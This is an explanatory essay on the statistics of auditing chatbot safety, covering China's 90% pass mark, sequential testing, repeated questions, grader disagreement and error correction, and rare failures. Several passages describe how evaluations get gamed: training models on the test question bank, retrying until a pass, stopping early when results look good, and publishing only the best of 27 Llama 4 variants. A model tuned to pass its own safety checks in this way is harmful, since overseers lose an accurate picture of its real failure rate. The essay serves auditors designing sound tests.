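China has a pass mark for chatbots that contains only one number. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654-2025) took effect on November 1, 2025. It mainly concerns services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, and supports their registration with the authorities.

The standard lists 31 risks, which include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, discriminating against women and violating privacy. At least 90% of a service's answers must be free of all 31. An appendix, marked "for reference", describes the test. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions at random from a question bank and grade the answers by hand. They also draw at least 1,000 for grading by software, such as keyword lists and classifiers. The service must reach 90% in both checks.

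A service could avoid nearly every risk by refusing to answer anything, so the appendix also requires a test of refusals. Testers ask at least 300 questions that the service should refuse and at least 300 that it should answer, on subjects such as Chinese history and customs. The service must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and at most 5% of the others.

Suppose a service gives acceptable answers to exactly 90% of such questions, and the graders make no mistakes. In a check of 1,000 questions, it needs 900 acceptable answers to pass and gets at least that many 53% of the time. Asking more questions would barely change this, because a service exactly on the pass mark always has about an even chance of passing. To be 95% confident that the true rate is above 90%, testers would have to require at least 916 acceptable answers.

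| True share of acceptable answers | Chance of at least 900 in 1,000 | Chance of at least 916 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 89% | 17% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 53% | 5% |
| 91% | 88% | 27% |
| 92% | 99% | 70% |
| 93% | over 99% | 96% |

The existing rule is still fairly good at keeping out services well below the mark. If a service scores exactly 900, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is above about 88.3%. If regulators would accept 88%, the rule is adequate, but the standard should then state 88% as the rate it guarantees.

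The refusal tests are less precise because they use fewer questions. A service passes if it wrongly answers no more than 15 of 300 questions. A service that refuses only 93% of the questions it should refuse will wrongly answer 21 on average, but about one time in ten it will wrongly answer 15 or fewer and pass. To be 95% confident that the refusal rate is above 95%, testers would have to allow no more than 8 wrong answers.

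A single overall percentage also doesn't show where the failures are. The bank must hold at least 2,000 questions, but only 20 need to concern the risk of endangering someone's physical or mental health. In a bank with these minimum numbers, a service could give a dangerous answer to all 20 and still score 99% overall. The check of 1,000 questions would include about ten of the 20, and the service would pass.

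The appendix requires neither repeated questions nor a confidence interval. Without repeats, testers cannot tell whether a system fails every time on a few questions or occasionally on all of them.

### Who holds the questions

All these probabilities assume that the model has not been trained on the test questions. The Chinese standard doesn't require an independent body to write the questions or keep them secret. It is meant for the companies that provide the services, though outside evaluators may also use it. Companies repeat the assessment in-house after important updates.

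The Standardization Administration of China suggests that companies build a "safety risk test question bank", use it to optimise the model and then test the model again. The standard uses a different name for the bank that testers use for the 90% pass mark, but no clause requires the two banks to contain different questions. Testers have to update the pass-mark bank at least once a month, but the standard sets no minimum number of new questions.

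Press reports suggest that companies prepare for the test. According to a July 2024 Wall Street Journal article quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, the regulator required companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions themselves. That article predates the present standard. TelecomLive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, which summarises a later Wall Street Journal report, describes agencies that act as exam tutors, training chatbots to pass.

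Training for a test can make a model better at the real task, but an auditor needs new questions to find out whether it has. Suppose a company trains its service on the whole question bank until 99% of its answers to those questions are acceptable, but only 85% are acceptable when users ask something new. The service will pass every time. Asking all 2,000 questions instead of 1,000 would measure the 99% more precisely but would not measure the 85% at all. An auditor can avoid this problem by keeping some questions from the company until the test and replacing them afterwards.

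Companies may also be able to try again after failing. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes someone whose company failed the review in an earlier period, never got a clear reason, made some adjustments and passed on the second attempt. The adjustments may have improved the model, but repeated attempts also raise the chance of passing without any improvement. A service with a true rate of 89% has a 17% chance of passing one check of 1,000 questions and a 60% chance of passing at least one of five. The standard sets no limit on attempts, so anyone interpreting a pass needs to know how many failures came before it.

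### Stopping when the result looks good

The same thing can happen inside a single test. Suppose an auditor plans to ask 299 questions and finds one failure. The table of sample sizes allows one failure in 473 answers, so the auditor asks another 174 questions, finds no more failures and passes the assistant. On its own, a test that allows no failures in 299 answers or one in 473 has a 5% chance of passing a system that fails 1% of the time. An auditor who starts with the first test and extends it to the second after one failure has a 7.6% chance of passing that system. If the auditor would also extend the test to 628 answers after a second failure, where the table allows two, the chance rises to 9.3%. An auditor who keeps extending the test this way without limit is certain to pass the system eventually.

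Each of the auditor's calculations is correct, but every extension adds another chance of getting a good result by luck, and the auditor stops only when a good result appears. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, point out that an ordinary confidence interval is valid only when the number of questions is fixed in advance. It can fail when the results determine when to stop.

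Medical researchers met this problem decades ago because they check a trial's data repeatedly, so that they can end it early if a drug clearly works. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article* reports McPherson's calculation that checking the data ten times, using the usual 5% threshold each time, raises the chance of a false positive to nearly 20%. A threshold of 1.07% at each check brings that chance back to 5%. McPherson also wanted researchers to write the number and timing of the checks into the trial's protocol.

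An auditor can likewise plan the extension before starting. For example, they could pass the assistant if its first 350 answers contain no failures. If there is exactly one failure, they continue to 514 answers and pass the assistant if there are no more. NIST calls this type of plan double sampling. This one has a 5% chance in total of passing a system that fails 1% of the time, but it requires 51 more answers before the first decision than a plan without an extension.

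If the auditor wants to look after every answer, they need a *confidence sequence*. This is a series of intervals, one for each number of answers, with a 95% chance that *all* of them contain the true rate. The auditor can then stop at any time, for any reason. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple way to build one, by dividing the permitted 5% error among all the possible stopping points. With $\delta = 0.05$, the interval after $n$ answers is

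$$\hat p \pm \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}, \qquad \delta_n = \frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

The shares $\delta_n$ shrink fast enough to add up to exactly 5%, however long the test runs. But the formula requires far more answers than necessary when failures are rare, because the width it gives doesn't depend on the observed failure rate. The auditor would need about 139,000 clean answers to show a failure rate below 1%.

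Hsu and Shekhar use more efficient methods, one of which treats the test as a series of bets against each possible failure rate. A basic version for the 1% limit needs only a running score:

1. Start with a score of 1.
2. Multiply the score by 0.998/0.99, or about 1.008, after each acceptable answer.
3. Multiply it by 0.002/0.01, or 0.2, after each failure.
4. Pass the system if the score ever reaches 20.

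If the true failure rate is 1%, the average multiplier is 0.99 × (0.998/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.2 = 1. The score then behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. If the failure rate is higher, the game is unfavourable. In either game, the gambler has at most a one in 20 chance of ever turning 1 into 20 (Ville's inequality). The auditor can therefore check the score after every answer.

The 0.002 in the multipliers is the failure rate the auditor guessed before the test. A bad guess makes the test slower but not invalid. With this guess, the system passes after 373 answers with no failures, and each failure adds about 200 to the number required. A system that really fails 0.2% of the time will pass eventually, after about 620 answers on average. It would have only a 55% chance of passing the fixed test, which requires 299 answers with no failures.

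The auditor also needs a way to stop testing when a system is bad. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one for repeated answers to a single prompt.

*Chance-Constrained Inference* has the tester stop and pass the system once the whole confidence interval lies below the limit, or stop and fail it once the whole interval lies above. This rule is sound with a valid confidence sequence, but the formula in the paper's appendix gives intervals slightly too narrow to form one. The error it permits at successive stages shrinks in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and the sum of those fractions grows without bound. An auditor can also set a maximum number of answers and refuse a pass to any system that has not passed by then.

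Hsu and Shekhar tried to further reduce the number of answers needed by choosing the most informative questions as the test went along. They used the records of earlier models to predict which questions a new model would get right. On some of their simulated data sets, picking questions uniformly at random worked better than their more elaborate rules.

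## Dividing the budget between questions, wordings, repeats and graders

The sample sizes for a pass mark assume that the answers are independent. An auditor who asks 100 questions ten times each gets 1,000 answers, but these usually contain much less information than answers to 1,000 different questions. If the homework assistant gives bad advice about thawing a chicken once, it will probably do so again when the auditor repeats the question, so the second failure tells the auditor little new. The auditor has to decide how to split a limited budget between new questions, new wordings, more repeats and more graders.

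### How much a repeat is worth

The *within-question correlation*, $r$, measures how alike the repeats of one question are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). To calculate it, the auditor splits the variation in results into two parts. $V_q$ is the variance of the failure rate from one question to another, and $V_{\text{rep}}$ is the average variance between repeats of the same question:

$$r = \frac{V_q}{V_q + V_{\text{rep}}}$$

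The correlation is 1 for System A, the hypothetical assistant that always fails on one question in 100 and never on the others, and 0 for System B, which fails 1% of the time on each question.

Suppose the auditor draws $Q$ questions at random and asks each one $k$ times, which gives $n = Qk$ answers. Differences between questions average out only over the $Q$ questions, but differences between repeats average out over all $n$ answers. The variance of the estimated failure rate, $\hat F$, is therefore

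$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat F) = \frac{V_q}{Q} + \frac{V_{\text{rep}}}{Qk} = \frac{V_q + V_{\text{rep}}}{n}\,\big[1 + (k-1)\,r\big]$$

With $n$ independent answers, the variance would be the same fraction without the bracket. The bracket, which statisticians call the design effect, is the factor by which repeating questions inflates the variance. Dividing by it gives the effective number of answers:

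$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, ten repeats of 100 questions give about as much information as 182 independent answers (1,000/5.5). The table shows the equivalent number for 1,000 answers in other cases.

| Repeats of each question | $r$ = 0.1 | $r$ = 0.5 | $r$ = 0.75 | $r$ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 909 | 667 | 571 | 500 |
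| 5 | 714 | 333 | 250 | 200 |
| 10 | 526 | 182 | 129 | 100 |

If the number of questions $Q$ stays fixed, adding repeats brings the equivalent number of independent answers closer to a limit of $Q/r$, where $r$ is the correlation between answers to the same question. With 100 questions and a correlation of 0.5, even a million repeats are equivalent to only about 200 independent answers.

Correlation between repeated answers to the same question can invalidate a pass mark. An auditor needs 299 independent clean answers to rule out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence. If they ask 30 questions ten times each and the answers to each question are perfectly correlated, the 300 clean answers count as just 30 independent ones. At the same confidence, they rule out only failure rates above about 9.5%.

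Correlations in real tests can be high. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 99 recent exercises from LeetCode, a website that automatically tests programs. Each model attempted each exercise five times with each of two prompts. Across the 14 models with comparable settings, the correlation between repeated attempts at the same exercise ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.744. At the median, a model's 495 attempts with one prompt give about as much information as 124 independent ones.

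Treating all 495 attempts as independent gave a confidence interval about half as wide as it should have been for a claim about new exercises. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking were too close to separate. Compared with a single attempt per exercise, even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most. On about 80% of the exercises, a model got the same result all five times, so repeats had little variation to average out.

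These figures come from programming exercises, mostly at a temperature of 0.3. A higher temperature or more exercises of medium difficulty would probably lower the correlation. An auditor of a homework assistant therefore has to measure the correlation on that assistant.

### When to repeat a question

For a fixed number of answers, the design effect is smallest when $k$ is 1. An auditor who wants only the average failure rate and can take new questions from pupils' records at no cost should ask each question once.

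Repeats can be worthwhile if new questions cost money. Let $c_q$ be the cost of a new question and $c_a$ the cost of generating and grading one answer. Zhou and colleagues' formula for the best number of repeats, rewritten in terms of the correlation, is

$$k^* = \sqrt{\frac{1-r}{r}\cdot\frac{c_q}{c_a}}$$

Suppose an expert charges $20 to write and check a food-safety question, each answer costs 80 cents, and the correlation is 0.5. The formula gives five repeats. A budget of $2,400 then pays for 100 questions asked five times each, equivalent to about 167 independent answers. The same budget would pay for 115 questions asked once, equivalent to 115 independent answers, or 66 questions asked 20 times each, equivalent to about 126.

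A claim about every question always requires repeats. To show that a system fails no more than 5% of the time on any of 100 questions, the auditor can ask each one 59 times and require all 5,900 answers to be clean. A system that exceeds the limit on even one question then has at most a 5% chance of passing. But a system that fails on each question only 0.1% of the time would pass about once in 370 attempts. To give good systems a fair chance, the auditor has to allow some failures and ask each question many more times.

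Repeats are also the only option when the claim covers a small, fixed pool of questions. A school district might want to know how the assistant handles the 15 emergencies on its list, such as an overdose or a severe allergic reaction. Once the auditor has asked all 15 questions, none are left to sample, so the term $V_q/Q$ disappears. For this kind of claim, the interval that treated Zhou and colleagues' 495 attempts as independent was about twice as wide as necessary.

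The auditor does not have to repeat all 15 questions equally often. A question with a failure rate of 50% gives more variable results than one with a failure rate of 2%. To estimate the average failure rate as precisely as possible, the auditor should repeat each question in proportion to $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, where $f$ is the question's failure rate. The question with the 50% failure rate should therefore get about 3.6 times as many repeats as the one with the 2% rate.

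Nobody knows these failure rates in advance, so Shen, Li and colleagues start by asking every question the same number of times (*Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, 2026). They then use most of the remaining budget on the questions whose answers seem to vary most. In tests on six models and 18 sets of questions, this reduced the variance of the average score, compared with equal repeats, by 12.8% with a budget of eight answers per question and by 33.6% with 64. Knowing the true failure rates would have reduced it by about 60%.

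To avoid bias, the researchers fix the weight of the first round in advance and ask every question at least once more in the second. But the method focuses on the average, so a question with a rare but dangerous failure may look stable in the first round and then get very few repeats.

In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) also consider budgets too small to cover every question in the pool. Their method uses disagreements between repeats to limit the estimation error. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, it produced intervals typically 31% narrower than those from uniform random sampling with the same budget of 1,100 answers.

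### Questions built from one template

Different questions can also resemble one another. An auditor might write "How long can cooked rice stay out of the fridge?" and then make nine more questions by replacing rice with other foods. If the assistant is wrong about rice, it may well be wrong about pasta. The formula for the effective number of answers still works, with $k$ as the number of questions per template and $r$ as the correlation between questions from the same template.

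*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, November 2026) tested how well this formula predicts the precision of a score. The main data came from GSM-Symbolic, which turns school mathematics problems into templates with changeable details. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems and measured how much one small mathematics model's score varied between sets. The standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points when all 100 problems came from different templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten problems each.

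The usual 95% confidence interval was about 13.5 points wide with either 100 templates or ten, because its formula uses the number of problems but not the number of templates. The interval contained the true score 99% of the time with 100 templates, but only 51% of the time with ten.

The correlation within a template was about 0.74, so 100 problems from ten templates provide only about as much information as 13 independent ones. The standard deviation should therefore have been 2.8 times as large as with 100 templates, but it was 3.5 times as large. The textbook formula assumes an unlimited supply of templates. In the test, each set of 100 templates included a large share of those available, so these sets differed less from one another than the formula predicts. After Qiu allowed for this, the prediction was almost exact.

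The effect depends heavily on what the questions share. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real repair tasks from 12 software projects, the correlation within a project was only about 0.04. Drawing 40 tasks from two projects raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points, so they gave about as much precision as 26 randomly chosen tasks.

When a test draws on very few sources, such as a single project for all 40 tasks, an auditor cannot tell from it how much the score would change with other sources. Qiu tried a standard remedy, estimating the uncertainty by resampling whole projects from the test. The resulting 95% intervals contained the true score 53% of the time with two projects and never with one. When the ordinary interval was instead widened using a correlation taken from ten earlier systems' results, it contained the true score 94% or 95% of the time. An auditor could likewise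 use earlier audits of similar assistants to plan a new audit.

### Wordings and graders in one formula

An auditor who also varies the wording and the grader has more sources of variation to average out. Suppose there are $Q$ questions, $W$ wordings, $G$ graders and $k$ repeats, and each grader grades $k$ fresh answers to every wording of every question. Messing gives a formula for the variance of the average result. Without its terms for temperature and for more complicated combinations, it becomes

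$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat F) = \frac{V_q}{Q} + \frac{V_w}{W} + \frac{V_g}{G} + \frac{V_{qw}}{QW} + \frac{V_{qg}}{QG} + \frac{V_{wg}}{WG} + \frac{V_{\text{rep}}}{QWGk}$$

The first three terms cover questions that are harder than others, wordings that cause more failures overall, and graders who are stricter overall. The next three cover combinations of these effects. For example, $V_{qg}$ is large if one grader is strict about food safety and another about medicines. The last term covers the variation that remains between repeats.

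The wording term $V_w$ applies when the auditor uses the same variations for every question, such as adding "Please answer briefly" to all of them. If each question has its own paraphrases, no wording is common to the whole test, so wording affects the result only through its combinations with particular questions and graders.

Adding more questions reduces every term in the formula with $Q$ in the denominator, but it does not change $V_g/G$.

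Suppose the assistant fails about 5% of the time and the variances, in squared percentage points, are 200 for questions, 150 for repeats, 80 for question-wording combinations, 40 for question-grader combinations, 4 for graders and 0.25 for wordings. The other term is zero. Each plan in the table uses 1,000 graded answers.

| Questions | Wordings | Graders | Repeats | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
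| 100 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2.8 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 2.6 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.2 points |
| 250 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1.6 points |

In the plan with 1,000 questions and one grader, the grader variance accounts for 85% of the total variance, even though it is only 4 and the question variance is 200. This is because the grader variance is the only large term that is not divided by the number of questions.

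This calculation treats the graders as a sample from all the graders the auditor might reasonably have used. The auditor can instead name one grader in the certificate and state the failure rate "as graded by" that person or model. This removes the grader term from the calculation, but the auditor can then no longer claim that another competent grader would agree.

A grader may favour one system over another, and asking more questions does not remove that preference. Anand (2026) measured this limit in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, using 350,000 verdicts by nine AI graders. On MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, two graders with 30 questions distinguished the systems as reliably as one grader with 77. With one grader, no number of questions was enough to reach a slightly higher level of reliability.

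The limit mostly disappeared when the graders compared two answers directly instead of giving each a score. But a system then won 8.6 percentage points more often when the grader saw its answer first. Direct comparison is also of little use for certifying whether an answer is acceptable, since the better of two answers may still be dangerous.

### Estimating the variances from a pilot

The auditor needs the variances before choosing a plan, and can estimate them with a pilot, a small version of the test that varies everything at once. For example, a pilot with 30 questions, three wordings, three graders and two repeats produces 540 grades. Statistical software then estimates each variance by comparing results that differ in only one respect.

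With only questions and repeats, an auditor can do the calculation by hand. Suppose the auditor asks each of 40 questions twice. The assistant passes both times on 34 questions, fails both times on four, and passes only once on the other two.

1. For each question, calculate $2\hat f(1-\hat f)$, where $\hat f$ is the share of its two answers that failed. This is 0.5 for the two mixed questions and 0 for the rest, so the average over 40 questions is 0.025. This estimates $V_{\text{rep}}$.
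2. Calculate the variance of the 40 values of $\hat f$, which is 0.099.
3. Some of that variance comes from having only two repeats, so subtract half of $V_{\text{rep}}$. This leaves 0.087 as the estimate of $V_q$.
4. The correlation is 0.087/(0.087 + 0.025), or about 0.78.

At that correlation, ten repeats of 100 questions would give only about as much information as 125 independent answers. The estimate is rough, but Zhou and colleagues used two or three repeats of half their exercises to predict the correlation in the other half to within about 0.1 on average. They recommend spending most of the remaining budget on new questions.

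A pilot needs at least two repeats of each combination, because otherwise chance can look like an effect of wording. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* by giving AI graders identical prompts and treating them as different wordings. With two verdicts per combination, the usual calculation still found a wording effect for the grader Qwen. When the calculation used agreement between repeats to remove chance variation, the effect was close to zero. In another comparison, the same correction reversed which of two graders seemed more sensitive to wording.

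They also found that lowering Qwen's temperature to zero made its repeated verdicts almost always agree, but its corrected sensitivity to wording rose nearly fivefold. So a grader set to temperature zero may give consistent verdicts under any one set of instructions but change its verdicts when someone rewords the instructions.

Asking the same grader to judge the same answer again adds little information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports correlations of 0.50 to 0.93 between repeated verdicts on the same answer, so ten verdicts carried only as much information as 1.1 to 1.8 independent ones. In Anand's study, the service that passed requests to the graders was storing their replies, and at first 99.8% of the repeats were copies of an earlier verdict. Anyone who had not checked the reply identifiers would have concluded that the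 graders were perfectly consistent.

Pilots work badly when failures are rare. If an assistant fails 1% of the time, a pilot of 40 questions, each asked twice, has between a 45% and a 67% chance of finding no failures, depending on the correlation between answers to the same question. If it finds none, every estimated variance is zero. The cautious response is to assume a correlation of 1 and count questions instead of answers.

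### What Messing found

Messing applied the full method to several datasets, and the main source of variation differed between them. The safety data came from AILuminate, a benchmark published by the industry group MLCommons. Four models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, answered 36 prompts about hazards such as violent crime and self-harm. Three AI graders then judged 141 of the answers using several versions of the instructions.

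| Source of variation in the average safety score | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Choice of grader | 43.8% |
| Differences between answers within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| Combination of answer and grader | 16.7% |
| Combination of wording and grader | 12.4% |
| Wording alone | under 0.5% |

The three terms that involve the grader add up to 73%. When Messing left out each grader in turn, this total stayed between 68% and 83%, so it was not due to one unusual grader. The graders judged about 94% of the answers to be safe, and they mostly disagreed about the rest.

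The graders worked on finished answers, so the figure for wording covers only the wording of the graders' instructions. Rewording the 36 questions put to the four models could have had a much larger effect, but this experiment did not measure it.

The shares also depend on the size of the test. The choice of grader and the combination of wording and grader account for 56% of the variance, and collecting more answers reduces neither part, so even unlimited answers would cut the standard error by at most a quarter. Messing calculated that using three graders and three sets of instructions, instead of one of each, would cut it by 49% at nine times the cost. The largest plan would cost 120 times as much as the basic one and reduce the error by only another 5%.

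On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, an answer key replaced the grader. Differences between questions within a subject made up 72.2% of the variance, differences between subjects another 7.7%, and all the wording terms together 2.7%. Messing compared three ways to use the same number of requests. Asking each question three times produced errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those of a plan based on a 30-question pilot, which added new questions first and new wordings only after the questions ran out. With large budgets, the pilot-based plan's error was about half that of a plan that used one wording throughout.

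The small share for wording depends on what counts as a wording. Messing excluded a fifth version of the prompt, which did not tell the models to answer with a letter, because many of the responses were cut off before they reached an answer. If Messing had kept that version and counted those responses as wrong, the share for wording would have been 70%.

A third data set, from Chatbot Arena, contained 4,676 pairs of answers that people had already compared. Intervals based on one AI grader with one set of instructions became less trustworthy as the sample grew, because they narrowed around that grader's opinion. With 2,000 pairs, a 95% interval contained the whole panel's average verdict only 78% of the time. Averaging over three graders and five sets of instructions fixed this, and also raised agreement with the human voters from 67.0% to 72.5% when the graders used a five-point scale.

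Averaging also makes a score harder to manipulate. Meta privately tested 27 variants of its Llama 4 model on Chatbot Arena before launch. Messing estimated that a developer who tests 27 equally good variants and publishes only the best score would gain 56 rating points with a single AI grader and 32 with the averaged panel.

Graders can agree and still be wrong, and Messing leaves checking their accuracy to comparisons with human verdicts. The method also doesn't yet measure whether a grader favours particular systems, the problem Anand studied. MLCommons, which publishes AILuminate, paid Messing's salary for the work. Messing also discloses investments in AI-related companies and a forthcoming job at Google DeepMind.

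### The Dice Roll Method and its correction

Many auditors would prefer a fixed number of repeats to a pilot. The Dice Roll Method, Żatuchin's protocol for studying which brands a model recommends by asking it the same question repeatedly, originally advised 5 to 7 repeats for exploratory work, 10 to 12 to confirm a finding and 15 to 20 for rigorous work.

Żatuchin has since withdrawn this advice. The first version's analysis program loaded the real data, but a later step replaced it with generated artificial data, and the reliability figures behind the three recommendations came from that. A separate check for changes over time counted occurrences of the word "Research" in each answer instead of brands.

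The corrected version measures reliability with a coefficient, $G$, which is the share of the variation in questions' average results that comes from real differences between the questions. With $k$ repeats,

$$G = \frac{V_q}{V_q + V_{\text{rep}}/k}$$

Researchers often aim for a $G$ of at least 0.8. Solving for $k$ gives the new rule:

$$k = 4\,\frac{V_{\text{rep}}}{V_q} = 4\,\frac{1-r}{r}$$

The auditor runs a pilot of about ten repeats, estimates the two variances and calculates $k$. In a study that put 250 questions to three models, the correlation was 0.84 and one repeat was enough. In another, which put five versions of a question about Valentine's gifts to Gemini, the correlation was 0.07. The rule gave 56 repeats, but the uncertainty range started at 19 and had no upper limit. The five versions produced such similar numbers of brands that the data were not enough to estimate how many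 repeats would tell them apart.

Żatuchin also tested the approach on three data sets from other research teams, with a plan fixed in advance. None of the data sets concerned brands. In one, ChatGPT had answered 62 political questions 100 times in each of five roles. The first ten rounds predicted the reliability of averages over 20 and 50 rounds to within 0.038. Across the three data sets, 37 of 39 predictions came within the agreed margin and the other two partly did. The claim that five repeats are always too few failed in all three.

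Żatuchin is chief executive of Rankfor.AI, which uses the protocol in a commercial product, and all five original studies are Żatuchin's own. The variance rule comes from educational testing and is much older than the product.

In a safety audit, a high $G$ means that the auditor can tell questions with many failures from questions with few, but it is not enough to rule out a rare failure on any of them or to compare two wordings. In Żatuchin's simulations, the main test detected a large difference between two wordings only 15% to 19% of the time with five repeats of each. It needed 15 to 25 repeats of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

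### When the grader is wrong

A grader can miss a real failure or raise a false alarm about an acceptable answer, but so far we have treated its verdicts as correct. *Sensitivity* is the share of real failures the grader catches, and *specificity* is the share of acceptable answers it passes. The false-alarm rate is 100% minus the specificity.

Suppose the assistant's true failure rate is 0.5%, and an AI grader catches 90% of failures and raises false alarms on 2% of acceptable answers. Out of 100,000 answers:

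| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Acceptable answers | 1,990 | 97,510 | 99,500 |
| Total | 2,440 | 97,560 | 100,000 |

Only 450 of the 2,440 flagged answers, about 18%, are real failures. The measured failure rate is 2.44%, nearly five times the true rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) explains that when violations are rare, the relative error is roughly the false-alarm rate divided by the true rate. Missed failures affect the total much less.

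Real graders have this problem too. *HALLMARK* (2026) examines tools that look for invented citations in academic papers. If 2% of citations are invented, only 4% of GPT-5.1's flags are correct. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes 21 AI graders at MagicSchool, an educational software company, where even a 1% false-alarm rate could produce far more false alarms than real failures and overwhelm the staff who review the flags.

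A pass mark that allows no failures is useless with such a grader, because even a perfect assistant would have only about a one in 420 chance of getting through 299 answers without a false alarm.

If the auditor knows the grader's error rates, they can correct the result. Let $p$ be the share of answers the grader flags, $s$ the sensitivity and $a$ the false-alarm rate. The grader flags real failures at rate $s$ and acceptable answers at rate $a$, so $p = Fs + (1-F)a$. Solving for the true failure rate gives

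$$F = \frac{p - a}{s - a}$$

In the example, this is (2.44% − 2%)/(90% − 2%) = 0.5%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to AI graders. The auditor estimates $s$ and $a$ from a calibration set, which contains answers that both people and the grader have judged.

The error rates are then estimates too, which adds uncertainty. If people have judged $m_1$ real failures and $m_0$ acceptable answers, the approximate variance of the corrected rate is

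$$\frac{1}{(s-a)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-F)^2\,\frac{a(1-a)}{m_0} + F^2\,\frac{s(1-s)}{m_1}\right]$$

When failures are rare, the middle term makes up most of the total. With 100,000 automatically graded answers and a calibration set of 1,000 acceptable answers and 100 failures, the 95% interval for the failure rate runs from 0% to about 1.5%, so the auditor still cannot show that the rate is below 1%. With 10,000 acceptable answers in the calibration set, the interval narrows to about 0.2% to 0.8%.

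But if people graded 10,000 of the assistant's answers and the auditor ignored the AI grader, the interval would be about 0.4% to 0.6%. Lee and colleagues show that automatic grading gives a more precise estimate than human grading alone only for some combinations of error rates and true score, and this example is not one of them.

The correction also assumes that the grader's error rates on the calibration set apply to the test answers. Lee and colleagues prove that it still works when the test set has a different mix of correct and incorrect answers from the calibration set, provided the grader's chance of error depends only on whether the answer is correct. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows what happens when that condition fails.

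Fiedler measures a grader's quality by $J$, its sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1. A perfect grader scores 1, and one that flags answers at random scores 0. When Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions, its $J$ was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. The correction divides by $J$, so a value of 0.09 magnifies any mistake in the error rates about elevenfold. In one comparison of the two models' biology answers, using the same error rates for both led to the confident conclusion that the worse model was better. Fiedler recommends calibrating the grader separately for each model and publishing $J$ with its interval.

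Easy questions cause a similar problem. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) estimated graders' error rates on a full set of questions and used them to correct the scores on easier parts of it. Of the 35 corrected scores, 30 came out above 100%. Similarly, a corrected failure rate can come out negative, for example if the grader flags 1.8% of the assistant's answers and the assumed false-alarm rate is 2%.

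Flagging an answer only if two graders both fail it reduces false alarms. If their errors were independent, two graders like the one in the example would catch 81% of failures and raise false alarms on 0.04% of acceptable answers, so 91% of flags would be real. Real graders make some of the same mistakes, so the gain is smaller. Anand found that graders from different model families disagreed about twice as much as graders from the same family, so two versions of one company's model are a poor choice. MagicSchool uses panels for its most serious categories and passes an answer if any grader passes it. It also keeps a collection of severe failures that its graders should always catch, so that reducing false alarms does not make them too lenient.

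For rare failures, it is usually better to have people check every flagged answer. In the example, they would read 2,440 answers and confirm 450 failures. Dividing 450 by the grader's sensitivity of 90% gives an estimate of 500 failures in 100,000 answers, or 0.5%. If the sensitivity was measured on 100 real failures, the 95% interval is about 0.44% to 0.56%. That is narrower than the interval from grading 10,000 answers by hand, and people read only about a quarter as many answers. The auditor can also use a pass mark again, but because the grader misses one failure in ten, ruling out a failure rate above 1% takes 332 answers without a confirmed failure instead of 299.

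The hard part of calibrating the grader is finding 100 real failures. At a failure rate of 0.5%, people would have to read about 20,000 of the assistant's answers to find them. An auditor can write bad answers or take them from a weaker system, but those may be easier to spot. If the grader catches 90% of the failures taken from the weaker system but only 60% of the assistant's own, the true failure rate is 1.5 times the estimate.

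## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one answer out of 100,000. A test of 1,000 answers has about a 1% chance of including such a failure. If the service gives ten million answers a day, users get about 100 of these dangerous answers a day. By the rule of three, an auditor needs about 300,000 clean answers to show that the failure rate is below one in 100,000. To show that it is below one in ten million, which would still allow one failure a day, the auditor needs 30 million.

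### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers reached this limit long before chatbots existed. A common requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of 1,141,550 years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years, and one failure is far too few to estimate the failure rate precisely.

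Engineers could also try to extrapolate from how a program's failure rate falls as they remove its bugs. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs at first and on 0.08% after five repairs. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required failure rate after about 17 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs alone would take about 42 years at 1,000 tests a minute.

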